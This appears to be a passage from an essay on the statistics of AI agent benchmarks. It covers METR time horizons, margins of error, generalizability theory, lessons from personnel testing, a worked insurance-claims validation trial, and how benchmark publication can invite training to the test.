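| 400 | 5 |
| 2,300 | 2 |

A benchmark with 100 tasks in each of O\*NET's 23 job families would have 2,300 tasks, about ten times as many as METR's 2026 suite. If all families counted equally, the overall average would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, but the margin within each family would still be 10. Measuring each combination of three task lengths and two levels of messiness just as precisely in every family would take 13,800 tasks. Evaluators could use fewer tasks by assuming that length and messiness have similar effects across fields, but they would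 have to test that assumption.

Comparing two agents takes fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. If they get the same result on 80 of 100 tasks and each solves about half of the other 20, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 9 points. With a separate set of 100 tasks for each agent, it would be about 14 points.

The blog post *How to game the METR plot* criticises METR's original suite for having too few tasks in the range that mattered most in 2025. The best models' time horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, but only 14 of the 170 tasks were that long. A success rate measured on those 14 tasks alone has a margin of error of 26 percentage points, or more if some of the tasks are variants of one another. METR accounts for such similarity in its confidence intervals by resampling task families as well as individual tasks and runs.

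A few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and in none at tasks of two to four hours, so the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. According to the post, the longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. A model with a 30% chance of succeeding at each such task would still fail all six about 12% of the time, if the results were independent. Claude's failure on the longer tasks could therefore be partly due to chance, or to a weakness in cybersecurity.

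The curve behind METR's estimates also uses results from tasks shorter and longer than those 14. In the comments on the post, a METR employee showed that a differently shaped curve also produced exponential growth. Another reader estimated each horizon mainly from tasks of similar length and got somewhat wider intervals but a similar trend. The criticism therefore undermines exact horizons and comparisons between models released close together more than it undermines the long-run trend. But these checks all reuse METR's tasks, so they provide no evidence about other kinds of work.

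METR's larger 2026 suite made its estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But newer models soon solved most of the hard tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

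### Separating tasks, runs, graders and fields

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, treats a score as one of many that a researcher could have obtained under equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes its two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, such as tasks or graders. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores would be under other designs, such as one with more tasks and fewer graders.

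GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. If we assume a 50% success rate on the mixed tasks, differences between tasks account for two-thirds of the variation and differences between runs for one-third. We can then compare three designs:

| Design | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 9.8 points |
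| 100 tasks, 6 runs each | 600 | 8.3 points |
| 600 tasks, 1 run each | 600 | 4.0 points |

Five extra runs per task barely help, while the same number of runs spread over new tasks cuts the margin by more than half.

Graders can limit reliability in a way that extra tasks cannot fix. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that AI judges gave to answers from language models. With a single judge and a growing number of tasks, reliability approaches a ceiling:

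ceiling = A / (A + J)

A is the variance from real differences between the systems, and J is the variance from individual judges favouring particular systems. If A is 60 and J is 40, reliability with one judge can't exceed 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6, however many tasks the judge scores. A second judge halves the effect of J and raises the ceiling to 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.

On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, Anand found a ceiling of 0.60 with nine AI models as the pool of possible judges and 0.80 with only the six current ones. When Anand had judges choose between two answers instead of rating each separately, the ceiling rose to 0.99 in a comparison of 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators using such comparisons should show each pair in both orders. The formula also applies to human graders, although J may be very different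 for a lawyer reviewing a contract.

Generalizability theory distinguishes relative error, which affects comparisons between agents, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all scores up or down. A strict grader who takes ten points off every agent's score adds only to absolute error.

One agent's lead over another can also vary between fields. Suppose agent B leads agent A by an average of 10 points across five fields, and the true lead varies between fields with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even with perfect measurements in those five, a forecast of B's lead in a sixth has a standard error of √(15² + 15²/5), or about 16 points. With 20 fields it is still more than 15. Testing more fields makes the average lead more certain, but B could still trail A in a new field. To forecast the lead there more precisely, an evaluator has to know what makes fields differ or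 test the new field directly.

### Forecasting before the trial

In a predictive validation study, researchers use benchmark scores to forecast how well agents will do in an untested occupation, then check the forecast in a field trial. They should record the forecast, its uncertainty and the definition of success before the trial starts. Naam compared benchmark horizons with work at OpenAI and Google after the results were known, so people can still argue about which reliability level and human times to use. Recording a forecast would require researchers to choose both in advance.

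A trial should randomly assign comparable tasks to people working alone and people using an agent. Researchers can then measure how often the employer accepts the agent's work, how long people spend correcting it and what the finished work costs. They should also follow some results for months, because an error that nobody notices at first can cost more than an obvious failure.

Forecasters also have to specify what kind of task they mean. In an updated analysis of METR's data, Moss distinguishes success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from average success on tasks drawn at random. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on a typical task, 99% on an easy one and 17% on a hard one. If all three are equally common, an employer who hands over whatever work arrives should expect an average success rate of about 65%.

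One correct forecast could be luck, so researchers would need to repeat the study in several occupations. If their 80% forecast ranges are accurate, about eight out of ten results should fall inside them. Four or fewer of ten would do so less than 1% of the time, provided the occupations are independent.

### Lessons from personnel testing

Psychologists have faced a similar question about employment tests. If a test predicts performance among bank clerks, can an employer use it to choose insurance clerks without a new study? Results differed so much between workplaces that many psychologists once thought every employer needed its own study. From the 1970s, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that much of this variation came from small samples and other statistical problems.

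Suppose a test has a true correlation of 0.3 with performance in every workplace. In studies of 68 people each, the standard error is about 0.11, so chance could easily produce correlations anywhere from 0.08 to 0.52. Schmidt and Hunter's method, called validity generalisation, combines many studies and subtracts the variation expected from chance and other flaws to estimate how much variation remains. Similarly, if an agent completes 8 of 20 tasks in one field and 12 of 20 in another, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 15 points and could easily be due to chance.

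Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of employment tests gave cognitive ability a central place and has been cited more than 6,500 times. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* reports that the summary presented only correlations corrected for errors in measuring job performance and for range restriction. Range restriction arises because employers hire mostly people with high scores, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores, which lowers the correlation with performance.

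The size of this correction depends on how much wider the applicants' range is. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.25. If applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as employees' scores, the standard formula raises the correlation to 0.36. If they vary only 1.1 times as much, the formula raises it to 0.27.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had systematically overcorrected for range restriction. They concluded that selection procedures are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychology, reports that structured interviews may be a better predictor than cognitive ability, and possibly the best. Some psychologists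 still defend the older approach, and part of the dispute is whether researchers can estimate range restriction in one set of studies and apply the estimate to others.

Evaluators of agents could make a similar mistake by applying a correction from one field to another. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, but that finding wouldn't justify halving an agent's score on insurance work. Evaluators could publish both observed and corrected values, as Sackett and colleagues did.

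The comparison with people is limited because developers change how they train each new AI model. Evaluators would therefore need to keep rechecking even a well-established link between software scores and office work.

### From software scores to insurance claims

Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks on a software benchmark, and a consultant predicts that it will handle at least 75% of an insurer's home claims acceptably. A claims handler reads the policy, finds out what happened, decides whether the evidence is sufficient and sets a payment. The software tasks test some of the reading and calculation this work requires, but not whether an agent can recognise an implausible account of a burst pipe.

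To test the prediction, the insurer would need:

- scores for several agents in software and other fields, to show how the consultant arrived at 75%
- a full log of recent claims, with the original files, including claims that nobody gave to AI
- separate decisions by two experienced handlers on the same claims, to show how often people agree
- handling, checking and correction times, with staff pay and the cost of running the agent
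- later appeals, reopened claims and incorrect payments

The insurer then randomly assigns new claims either to handlers working alone or to handlers who receive a draft decision from the agent. A person makes every final decision, so the trial does not leave customers to an untested system. Within the second group, specialists examine a stratified sample of 400 drafts without knowing who wrote them:

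| Type of claim | Share of claims | Drafts examined | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 70% | 150 | 80% |
| Disputed | 25% | 150 | 40% |
| Suspected fraud | 5% | 100 | 20% |

Weighted by their share of claims, 67% of the drafts are acceptable, with a margin of about 5 points. The upper end of this range is 72%, so the prediction of at least 75% was wrong. The agent may still be useful for simple claims.

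The failed prediction also does not prove that software scores are uninformative. If the insurer tests eight agents and those with higher software scores consistently handle claims better, the scores help it choose between agents even though they overstate how well the agents handle claims. A stricter test is whether the scores improve on a simple forecast based on each model's release date. Schmidt and Hunter similarly asked how much each employment test added to a test of cognitive ability.

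An agent can lose an insurer money even if handlers accept most of its drafts. Suppose a handler takes 40 minutes to do a claim alone and 10 minutes to check a draft, and rejects 33% of drafts and redoes those claims from scratch. The average time falls to 10 + 0.33 × 40, or about 23 minutes, which saves about $14 per claim at $50 an hour. But if 2% of the accepted drafts contain an unnoticed overpayment of $1,500 that a handler working alone would have avoided, these errors cost about $20 per claim, so the insurer would lose money even before paying for the agent.

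### Cost and training to the test

Measuring how long people take to complete tasks is expensive. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one attempt at each of 2,300 seven-hour tasks would cost $805,000. Lee calculates that one attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend several weeks on one. Sampling from a work log is cheaper because people have already done the tasks, although recorded times may include meetings and interruptions.

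Grading costs recur with every new model. If two graders each spend an hour on every result at $50 an hour, grading 2,300 tasks costs $230,000 per agent. Evaluators could start with the occupations where a wrong forecast would do the most harm, and grade a random subset when they want only a rough estimate.

A published benchmark can also become a training target. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the paper on HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, describes every task and gives its estimated time. A developer could train a model on many similar problems without seeing the originals. There are so few tasks in the relevant range that one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen the model's time horizon. The post does not claim that developers do this deliberately, since they have commercial reasons to train models on machine learning and cybersecurity anyway.

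Keeping tasks private reduces the problem. To protect its private tasks, METR tests open-source models only through providers that retain no data. Shi and colleagues propose drawing new tasks from recent user sessions at regular intervals. This works less well if a developer trains its models on those same sessions.

An evaluator can measure the effect of publication by randomly splitting a sample of tasks from a work log into a public half and a private half. If later models do much better on the public half, developers have probably trained on those tasks or very similar ones. With 100 tasks in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a small effect could go unnoticed.

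Training on tasks similar to the benchmark's is a problem only when scores rise and the work does not improve. An insurer would be pleased if practice on realistic claims made agents better at handling claims. A private half of the benchmark may not reveal the problem if it is drawn from the same old log as the public half. If a new agent scores 90% on both halves but handlers still accept only 67% of its drafts on new claims, the benchmark no longer predicts success at that job.
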